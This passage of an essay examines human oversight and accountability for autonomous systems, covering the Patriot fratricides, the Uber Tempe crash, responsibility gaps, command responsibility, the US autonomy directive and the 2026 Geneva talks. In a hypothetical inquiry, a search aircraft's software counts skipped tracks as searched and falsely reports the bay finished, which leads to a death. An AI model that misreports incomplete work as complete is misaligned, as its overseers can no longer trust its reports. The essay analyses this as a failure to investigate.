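A supervisor who spots an error must still understand the situation before stepping in. Suppose the coordinator needs 15 seconds to notice that aircraft three has turned towards the helicopter, 30 to work out what it is doing, 10 to decide and 5 to give the order. The aircraft takes another 20 to respond. The takeover lasts 80 seconds, during which the aircraft flies 1.2 kilometres. If the helicopter is 40 seconds away, she can't override the aircraft in time to prevent a collision, so the aircraft has to avoid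 the helicopter by itself.

In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, operators took an average of 82 seconds from selecting an aircraft with a problem to sending it a solution. The researchers couldn't separate the time operators spent understanding the situation from the time they spent solving the problem. A service can get a usable figure by introducing faults without warning during exercises and timing the whole process, including how long people take to notice the fault. A test of how fast a coordinator can press the stop button would miss most of the delay.

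### The Patriot missiles in 2003

The Patriot is an air defence system whose computers track objects by radar, classify them and can run much of an engagement automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot crews had the job of stopping ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

Late on 22 March, Greenwich time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), the battery had 60 seconds to decide. It fired, and both airmen died. According to SpaceNews, another battery locked on to a US F-16 two days later. The Americans mistook the battery for an enemy one, and the F-16 fired on it. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed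 its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Investigators stressed different causes. US Central Command blamed a failure in the Tornado's transponder, the device that answers a coded "friend or foe" signal. It also found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report. The British defence ministry, quoted in The Register (2004), described inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the Tornado. The RAF's board of inquiry also thought the computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which the Tornado's descent had matched, were too broad for the known threat from Iraq.

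A summary by the Defense Science Board (2005) gives the fullest account of the system as a whole. The Board found that the "friend or foe" system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Links between air defence systems were weak, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, but the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days.

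With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very accurate classifier can be wrong in a large share of its warnings. If it recognises all nine missiles and mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it will raise about four false alarms, so nearly a third of its warnings will be wrong. An operator who has learned that the software is 99.99 per cent accurate on friendly aircraft may not expect this. In the actual campaign, two of the 11 targets that Patriots engaged were friendly aircraft, which matches the 18 per cent that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

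The Defense Science Board still judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because no enemy missile caused damage or casualties in the areas it defended. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, better identification and a better shared picture of the airspace. More control alone would have done little to help the crew that shot down the Tornado. According to MIT Technology Review, the Patriot's screens show operators the computer's conclusions as icons. An operator with 60 seconds to decide, no reply from the aircraft and a poor link to other radars has hardly anything to check an icon against.

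### Approval at machine speed

The war in Ukraine has brought the same problem to many more decisions. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, available by May 2026, describes Avengers, a Ukrainian AI system that analyses images from drones and other cameras. It can identify up to 12,000 enemy targets a week. People still confirm the targets and allocate weapons. The article raises the question of when this confirmation stops being a real check because exhausted staff are approving recommendations they can't meaningfully re-evaluate.

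The weekly total isn't enough to tell whether reviewers can check each target properly. At 90 seconds each, checking 12,000 targets takes 300 hours, which eight people could do in an ordinary working week. If a proper check for civilians and friendly troops takes 15 minutes, the same list needs 3,000 hours and 75 people. The load also depends on how many targets arrive together and how many the army plans to attack. The article gives none of these figures and doesn't report how long reviewers spend or how many errors they catch. It makes a good case that approval could become nominal in Ukraine, but it has no measurements of how often this has happened.

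A second opinion article in The Cipher Brief, also available by May 2026, argues that there is little point in using AI if a reviewer repeats its work, and little point in having a reviewer who doesn't. This overlooks that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. An aircraft may sort through 10,000 pictures to find one possible survivor, leaving the coordinator only that picture to check. She can't find survivors in the pictures it discarded, but she can catch a seal that it mistook for a swimmer. The article accepts that reviewers still catch real errors in some work.

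Its argument is stronger where an attacker sets the pace. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of how long attackers take to exploit a software flaw after it is disclosed. The average fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. If a fix waits two days for a reviewer's approval, the break-in may already have happened.

### Fewer, earlier or slower decisions

The simplest remedy is to give each person fewer decisions. At 90 seconds a check, one reviewer can handle 28 recommendations an hour and stay within the 70 per cent limit. A service that can't hire nine reviewers could have people check only the doubtful or dangerous recommendations, plus a random sample of the rest to find the program's other mistakes. Ukraine would find it hard to add staff because its frontline units are at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, according to the article on the war.

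Dividing the machines between two people also has drawbacks. In one OFFSET shift, two commanders each took half of their team's area. The researchers measured the workload of one commander, who was never overloaded and said the arrangement had made the job easier. The other felt busier, partly because the two had to warn each other about orders near the boundary. There was only one such shift, which is enough to justify testing the arrangement but not adopting it.

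People can also make decisions before they are under time pressure. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to find and destroy incoming drones under rules that people set beforehand, without anyone approving each interception. The article on Ukraine argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than letting the interceptor act. This is plausible when a drone is seconds away, but the people who write the rules must then be as careful as someone reviewing each interception would have been. The Patriot's broad missile criteria were also set in advance, and the crew had a minute to discover that they didn't fit the situation. After 2003, the Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, which give crews another way to tell friend from enemy.

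When an action can wait or be undone, a service can let the machine start and give people time to correct it. The coordinator might let the program send a boat without her approval, because she can call it back, but require her approval before it abandons a search area. She might let an aircraft circle a doubtful shape until she has looked at the picture. A company could let its software isolate a suspect computer but require it to ask a person before deleting anything. Even a reversible action needs a deadline for correcting it, because a boat that has gone 20 minutes in the wrong direction needs another 20 to get back.

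An interceptor leaves no such room, because nobody can undo a hit and a delay may let the drone through. Its crew can still decide when to switch it on, which airspace it may defend and under what conditions to switch it off, such as when a friendly aircraft's transponder stops responding.

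## Who answers for harm done by a human-machine team

The earlier people make their decisions, the more can happen between the last human decision and the harm. A crew may switch on an interceptor an hour before it hits the wrong aircraft. A search may miss the corner of a bay where a survivor drowns, though nobody chose to leave it out. Under Australian doctrine, the commander is accountable for such a death, with or without fault, and must explain it. The doctrine doesn't settle whether anyone deserves blame or punishment, or who should compensate the family. Some philosophers argue that nobody can fairly be blamed for harm done by certain machines.

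### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with ordinary machines. Their manuals describe how they will behave, so an operator who follows the manual can predict what the machine will do and takes over control of it from the manufacturer. Someone who burns down a house with a candle that worked properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Society blames nobody when nobody had enough control. For example, radio signals take 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a technician on Earth who is steering a vehicle there isn't to blame if it falls into a hole during a sandstorm.

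Matthias then imagines that the Mars vehicle learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to choose its route. If this vehicle falls into a hole, no operator command caused the fall. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gained on Mars. Some machines learn by trial and error while they work, so mistakes are a normal part of their operation instead of a defect.

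In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He added that a machine can't take the blame itself, because punishment means nothing to it. Together, the two arguments run roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame people for harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. A machine that learns or chooses its own actions can do things that its makers could not foresee and its operators could not control.
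3. When such an action causes harm, neither the makers nor the operators meet the conditions for blame.
4. Nobody can fairly blame the machine.
5. Therefore, nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harm that machines do.

Most people would accept that blame requires control and foresight, but premise 1 doesn't specify what a person has to control and foresee. The AI Digital Ethics Utrecht course notes *Responsibility gaps* give a common reply. A commander who deploys a killer robot knows that it could commit what would be a war crime, and could have chosen not to deploy it, so the commander is at least partly responsible. Similarly, a coordinator doesn't have to foresee which corner an aircraft will skip if she knows that its software sometimes skips corners. Matthias makes a similar concession, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warnings.

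This reply works only if the risk was unreasonable. Suppose the aircraft fails on one search in 100, and the coordinator sends it because otherwise nobody would search the bay before dark. If the aircraft fails on this search, she was unlucky but did nothing wrong. An inquiry can still examine her decision to launch, and can judge it more easily than what the software did over the bay.

Premise 2 is true of fewer machines than it seems. Many systems stop learning before anyone uses them, and manufacturers can limit what the others learn to do. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns the traffic in a tall building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted that particular wait, but it could have added a fixed rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes.

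Another example is a program that looks for lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. Its designers made it more likely to raise false alarms than to miss a cancer. They can't know which healthy patients will get a frightening result, but they chose a design that would frighten some, and they can be asked to justify that choice. The premise is most convincing when a careful maker would not have thought of the danger. Matthias imagines a toy robot that learns to save its battery by galloping and then runs into a child. Even there, a speed limit would have reduced the danger without anyone foreseeing the gallop.

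Premise 3 becomes less plausible when more than two people are involved. A tester who left out an awkward case or a manager who cut the training can be blamed for that failure, even if neither controlled the whole outcome. But if everyone took reasonable care, none of them is even partly to blame for the death, however many people were involved.

Premise 4 is hard to dispute for today's machines. Nichols said that AI agents have no career to end and no guilty mind.

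Even if the conclusion is sometimes true, the family can still receive compensation. Matthias notes that taxes and insurance spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. A law can also require a machine's owner to pay for harm the machine causes, even without proof of fault. Even when the family is compensated, someone still has to investigate why the death happened and how to prevent another one.

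This leaves no one to blame for harm that careful people could neither foresee nor prevent. The same is sometimes true of accidents that don't involve autonomous machines. A more common danger may be that someone takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the person working with it can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology's reputation, much as the crumple zone at the front of a car protects the people inside during a crash.

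One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. Two days earlier, someone had mistakenly left the valves for the backup supply closed, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the water level from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

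Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The operators did make a mistake, but other people had designed the control room. Managers had also known about the clogging for weeks without shutting the reactor down, and had told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

Elish finds the same pattern in the loss of Air France 447. Airbus knew that speed sensors on this model could ice up and had started replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Regulators regard an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be judged to have failed. US aviation rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, although software now does much of the flying.

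The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had not delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the publicity came almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Patients' complaints of pain were also the technicians' only sign of the error. She therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly when an accident gets immediate publicity and the operator seems to have had a chance to prevent it.

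A reviewer with 15 seconds to approve each recommendation is in this position. The Straits Times column on human control of AI makes the same point about whoever takes the final decision in a badly designed system.

Elish studied a few famous accidents and how the American public understood them, so her work can't show how often operators are unfairly blamed. She also says her subject is perceived blame, not legal liability. Anyone who wants to call an operator a moral crumple zone must first find out how much that operator could see and do. Investigators have worked this out almost second by second for one death.

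### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the software did.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
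|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Classified her as an unknown object that was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, at first not moving and then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
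| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The car hit her at 39 miles an hour. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed its classification, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions. It therefore could not detect that she was walking across the road. It also could not treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a pedestrian's likely goal.

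Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise have made the car brake or swerve violently. The software did not alert the driver when the delay began. It was designed to brake hard after the delay only if that would prevent the collision, not merely to lessen the impact.

Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg moved. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. These results are probably somewhat too favourable, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

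The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. She was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and take over in an emergency, but her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

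The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road and the software because of her phone. It also listed failures by Uber that contributed to the crash:

- About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. This removed someone who might have noticed the danger or reminded the driver to watch the road.
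- Each car had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. In the 11 months to February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones, so they knew it happened.
- Uber had no safety division. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in safety management.

The NTSB also blamed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department. Arizona had a committee to oversee self-driving cars, but it met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. State officials had collected no information from the companies to monitor their safety.

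Tempe's police chief told a reporter soon after the crash that Uber would probably not be at fault, and that charges against the driver were possible. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal. The charge carried at least a year in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Billeaud and Snow's Associated Press report, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

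Vasquez doesn't fully fit Elish's description, because she probably could have prevented the death by doing her job. But her job was to watch a machine that seldom failed, which people do badly, as Bainbridge had warned. She had completed the test route 73 times with the software driving. Uber relied on her as its main safeguard in an emergency, yet gave her no useful warning and hardly checked that she was paying attention. It is fair to blame her for watching the show, but not for the decisions that made her almost the only protection.

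The crash also doesn't support the claim that nobody could be blamed. Uber had foreseen the danger, because it used motorised dummies to train drivers for people who cross outside crosswalks, yet its software couldn't anticipate such a crossing. The driver had enough control to avoid the crash, and managers could have kept the second person in the car.

### Command responsibility

International criminal law can hold a military commander responsible for crimes that someone else committed. The rule is in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. As Public.Law's *Rome Statute* sets it out, the main conditions are:

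- Forces under the commander's effective command and control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction, such as a war crime, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly.
- The commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or were about to.
- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop the crime, or to have it investigated and prosecuted.

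Effective control depends on what a commander can actually do, so senior rank alone isn't enough. Command responsibility makes commanders liable for their own failures, so one who never ordered a crime can still be guilty.

Other superiors, such as civilian officials, are harder to convict. Article 28, as reproduced in University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, requires them to have known about the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. For military commanders, the Australian Criminal Code requires knowledge or recklessness, which is more than the Rome Statute requires. A commander who carelessly left a report unread might therefore be guilty under the Rome Statute but not under Australian law.

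Some of the conditions for command responsibility apply easily to a machine. A commander may have more effective control over an autonomous aircraft than over a soldier, because the commander can set its boundaries, ground it or order a change to its software. Test reports and flight logs can show what the commander knew or should have known. But the commander can't punish a machine, only repair or withdraw it. A more basic problem is that command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine can't commit one because it has no guilty mind.

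Suppose an army's armed aircraft destroys an ambulance. If its operator recognised the ambulance and let the attack continue, the operator may have committed a war crime with the aircraft as the weapon. Article 28 could then apply to a commander who should have known this was about to happen and did nothing. But suppose the operator was busy with another aircraft, and the software mistook the ambulance for a supply truck. No subordinate has committed a crime, so Article 28 doesn't apply, even if the commander had read three test reports describing this mistake.

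The commander could still be guilty in another way, since Article 28 adds to other grounds of criminal responsibility. A commander who sent the aircraft out to destroy ambulances would be directly responsible for the attack. Carelessness is harder to prosecute as a war crime, but it can still break the law. According to Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders*, commanders can violate their duties under the laws of war without committing a war crime as the International Criminal Court defines it.

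This is a gap in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, and calling the machine a subordinate, as Hepworth and colleagues do, doesn't close it. Holding the whole military unit accountable wouldn't either, because the International Criminal Court tries individuals. Lawmakers could instead make it a crime to deploy a machine while ignoring evidence that it is likely to attack protected people. They could borrow the statute's tests of knowledge and prevention but would have to drop its requirement that a subordinate commit a crime.

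### Tracing one failure through the team

The death in the bay involved no war crime, so an inquiry can start with what each person was supposed to do. Suppose it finds the following. The aircraft's software cancels part of a track whenever the height sensor gives a doubtful reading, to keep the aircraft from hitting a cliff. On the evening of the search, salt on the sensor caused doubtful readings in one corner of the bay. The software cancelled the tracks there, counted them as completed, and reported at 17:50 that the whole bay had been searched. Two minutes later the coordinator sent the nearest boat elsewhere. The survivor drowned at about 18:40.

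| Role | Duty | Record to check | What the inquiry finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Make the aircraft report any water it leaves out, and warn users of its limits | Design decisions, list of known hazards, manual | An engineer had noticed that cancelled tracks counted as completed, but the company rated the fault as minor |
| Tester | Test the aircraft where the service will use it, and state what remains untested | Test plan, raw results, certificate | All 300 test searches were over open water, but the certificate said "coastal waters" |
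| Maintainer | Keep the height sensor clean and accurate | Maintenance log, sensor readings | The sensor was due for cleaning every 20 flying hours and had gone 31 |
| Commander (the coordinator) | Use the aircraft within its certificate, and give handlers a manageable workload | Orders, staffing plan, recording of her screen | She followed the certificate and relied on the report that the bay was finished |
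| Operator (the handler) | Watch the aircraft, and report gaps in the search | Recording of his screen, alerts, training record | His map showed the corner in grey, but no alert sounded |

The handler is the easiest person to blame, because the grey patch was on his screen for 50 minutes and a boat could have reached the corner in eight. But he was supervising three aircraft and spent the first 15 minutes after the report trying to restore a lost radio link. He had time to look during the remaining 35 minutes, but little reason to, because the aircraft had reported that the bay was finished.

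The inquiry can test this by giving ten other handlers the same screen and workload, without telling them what to look for. If eight also miss the patch, the display or the workload is probably at fault, but if only one does, the handler's lapse is more serious. The NTSB asked a similar question when it calculated what an attentive driver could have done in Tempe.

The inquiry can't divide blame for the death into percentages. A clean sensor would probably have prevented the gap, and accurately reporting it would have let the coordinator keep the boat nearby. Either would probably have been enough to prevent the death, so neither the maintainer nor the designer can use the other's failure as an excuse. The designer's failure is worse because the false report led both the handler and the coordinator to stop looking. The same fault would also occur on all six aircraft, while the dirty sensor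 affected only one.

On the evidence in the table, the coordinator met her duty, unless the staffing plan shows that she gave the handler more aircraft than he could supervise. If the head of the service set the staffing months earlier, the inquiry should examine that decision too.

Deciding who answers for harm requires good records. In Tempe, the safety driver told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not. The NTSB also compared Uber's data with recordings from the Volvo's own equipment. A rescue service should likewise keep a copy of each aircraft's log that the supplier can't alter. It should also keep the version of the software that was running, because an update could remove the evidence of a fault.

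People also need to record checks that find nothing wrong. Uber recorded spot-checks on its drivers only when the checks revealed a violation, so it couldn't show how often it had checked. If maintainers record only the dirty sensors, a missing entry could mean that a sensor was clean or that nobody checked it.

Suppose instead the records show that the sensor was clean, the testers had flown beside cliffs, and the software normally reported gaps correctly. The aircraft skipped the corner because of a combination of glare and swell that nobody could reasonably have tested. Then nobody deserves blame, although the coordinator still has to explain the death and the service's insurer may still have to pay the family. Once the inquiry has identified the fault, anyone who sends out the same aircraft without correcting it can no longer say the danger was unforeseeable.

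## Rules on human control of autonomous weapons

Rules on autonomous weapons are meant to ensure in advance that somebody will have enough control to deserve blame if an inquiry later investigates a death. Most governments say people should keep some control over such weapons, but they disagree about how much and whether a treaty should require it.

### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners made "meaningful human control" their demand in the 2010s, and many governments adopted the phrase before anyone had worked out exactly what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply a theory. They borrowed from philosophers who argue that people can be responsible for actions with outside causes, provided they can guide what they do by reasons. On this view, handing a decision to a machine doesn't automatically remove human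 responsibility for it.

"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems: A Philosophical Account" proposes two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, people must be able to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for it.

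Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot. A person who approves every shot without enough information to judge it doesn't have meaningful control.

A hypothetical gun defends a port against attack drones. An officer switches it on for an hour, after the authorities have closed the airspace. It fires only at small, fast objects heading for the port, and holds its fire if a transponder answers or a boat is in the way. The gun meets the tracking condition because it responds to the facts that bear on the officer's aim, which is to protect the port without harming anyone who poses no threat. She has watched its trials and knows that it can't tell a drone from a light aircraft that has no transponder, so she never uses it while the airspace is open. She also knows that she will answer for its shots. The gun therefore meets the tracing condition, although she approves none of its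 shots.

Suppose an armed aircraft targets supply trucks, which it recognises by their outline. Its commander wants to spare ambulances, but the software is not affected by a red cross on the roof, so the aircraft fails the tracking condition. The commander accepts responsibility but has heard only that the software is 95 per cent accurate. The engineers know that nobody tested it on ambulances, but they regard the choice of where to fly it as the army's business. Nobody both understands the aircraft and accepts responsibility for its use, so it fails the tracing condition too. Adding an operator with five seconds to approve each target would solve neither problem.

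Engineers could test tracking in a simulator by changing one fact at a time. Adding a red cross to a truck should stop the attack, while repainting it brown should make no difference. They could test tracing by asking the officer who will launch the aircraft to predict where it will fail, and comparing her predictions with the test results.

The conditions don't specify how many relevant facts a weapon must respond to, or how reliably. Every weapon ignores some relevant facts; the port's gun, for example, would shoot down a drone bringing medicine. The conditions also don't address the common objection that letting a machine decide whether a person dies is wrong however well the machine works. Some scholars whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens, a requirement the port's gun would not meet. Another thinks NATO's normal procedures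 for choosing targets are enough. Requiring a person to decide on each attack gives civilians another chance of protection when that person has time to look, but in a mass drone attack it would mostly produce hurried approvals.

### What the US directive requires

The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if a person can watch and stop it. The port's gun would therefore count as autonomous.

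A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. A missile is semi-autonomous if an operator sends it against the six tanks crossing a bridge, but autonomous if she tells it to find and destroy any tank of the same model in the valley.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous can depend on how people use it as well as on how it works. A missile that finds its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its crew follow procedures that make the missile likely to encounter only the targets they chose. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, points out that some weapons in service can now operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because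 of doctrine and policy. Such a weapon can avoid the strictest review even though its software is capable of the autonomous operation that the review is meant to examine.

The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", but the US government explained in 2018 that the right level can vary between weapons, types of warfare and functions of the same weapon. People can exercise this judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, so they don't have to steer it or approve each target.

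The directive gives different duties to the people who approve, prepare and use these weapons:

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Senior Pentagon officials | Review autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service |
| Heads of the armed services | Test weapons in realistic conditions, test them again after changes, obtain legal reviews and certify operators' training |
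| Commanders of major operational forces | Use each weapon in keeping with its design, tests, training and approval, and not extend its use beyond what the rules allow without approval |
| Anyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon | Take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement |

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both senior reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the review before development, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the one before the weapon enters service. At the second review, they must verify that tests have shown people can exercise appropriate judgment with the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantial change to the weapon's software, targets or surroundings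 can require a new review.

A weapon must also complete its attack within a time and area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request more instructions. This limits what the weapon may do after its commander loses contact with it. But the directive's goal is an acceptable risk of hitting the wrong target, not the lowest possible risk, because the risk would be lowest if the weapon never fired.

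Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review. Neither do supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects rather than people. The port's gun would probably be exempt. A missile defence system like the Patriot might be too, even though it shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

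The directive doesn't apply to cyber operations, unarmed vehicles or mines, so it would not cover the AI agents for cyber operations that Nichols wants officers to command.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, and complained of secrecy. A 2019 report for Congress had found no weapon known to have gone through the senior review that the directive's 2012 version created. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. The lack of known reviews could mean that no weapon needed one, that the exemptions covered all of them, or that the reviews were secret. Congress has since required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notice of any waiver.

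### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The order was part of National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which also requires a yearly review of the directive, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

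The deadline passed in early September. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is the best public guide to what the rules require. The rules may still have changed, because the Pentagon has already changed a related document without announcing it. In April it approved a new doctrine on choosing targets, which Bloomberg later obtained. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine describes a future shift from people starting actions to AI starting them while people monitor, and says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

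The two statements are compatible if the doctrine describes the future and the reply describes the present. But the reply promises more than the directive, which allows a weapon to select and attack targets by itself once it has passed the required reviews. A press statement is also easier to change than a directive.

Some soldiers want the limit to depend on where the weapon is used. Ray Ramos, a former platoon leader in the US Army Rangers, thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. In close combat, he argues, a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and machines lack the judgment to tell which. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) supports this with his own mistake. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters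 were approaching. He authorised his men to fire, they fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that it was his decision and his responsibility.

Ramos's story supports keeping someone who understands the decision and will answer for it, as the tracing condition requires. It doesn't show that people identify targets better than machines do. Ramos says an AI system that flagged contradictions in the evidence might have helped him, and a better sensor could have improved his decision without replacing him.

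### The talks in Geneva

The United Nations talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

The talks have moved away from the phrase "meaningful human control", and drafts by the convention's expert group have instead used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This combines "judgment" from the US directive with the "control" that campaigners wanted. "Context-appropriate" allows the requirement to differ between a gun covering a closed port and an aircraft over a town. It also lets governments accept the same wording even if they disagree about how much control a weapon needs.

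Anews, a Turkish news channel, reported that the experts had reached consensus on elements of a possible set of rules by the time the member states met in Geneva for a review conference in November 2026. The experts had not agreed whether those rules should be legally binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference start negotiating a binding agreement.

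The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November without doing so. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to a Swiss broadcaster's report in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts have 2027 and 2028 to draw up an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures, and in 2028 they are to recommend its legal form. The decision itself creates no new restrictions, as NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) notes.

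About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian news report, relays a Guardian account in which Russia did the most to block the proposal. Diplomats said that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates had looked for a text that everyone could accept. According to the same account, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey were among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, yet European and NATO states generally, as well as China and Iran, supported or were open to a new protocol. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, so it is uncertain how many states would sign a binding protocol.

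Supporters of a treaty argue that autonomous weapons create problems that existing law was not written for. The person who activates one may not know which target it will hit, or when and where. Opponents reply that the law of war already applies to every weapon. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions.

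Existing law covers autonomous weapons, as opponents of binding rules say, but its general duty to take precautions doesn't specify whether the commander of the truck-hunting aircraft must test it on ambulances, how long it may search, or whether it may fly over a town. Each army now answers such questions for itself, and a new agreement could set common answers for everyone. Self-interest is probably another reason for the opposition. Campaigners blame major military powers for the resistance, and several of the states that opposed binding rules are developing such weapons.

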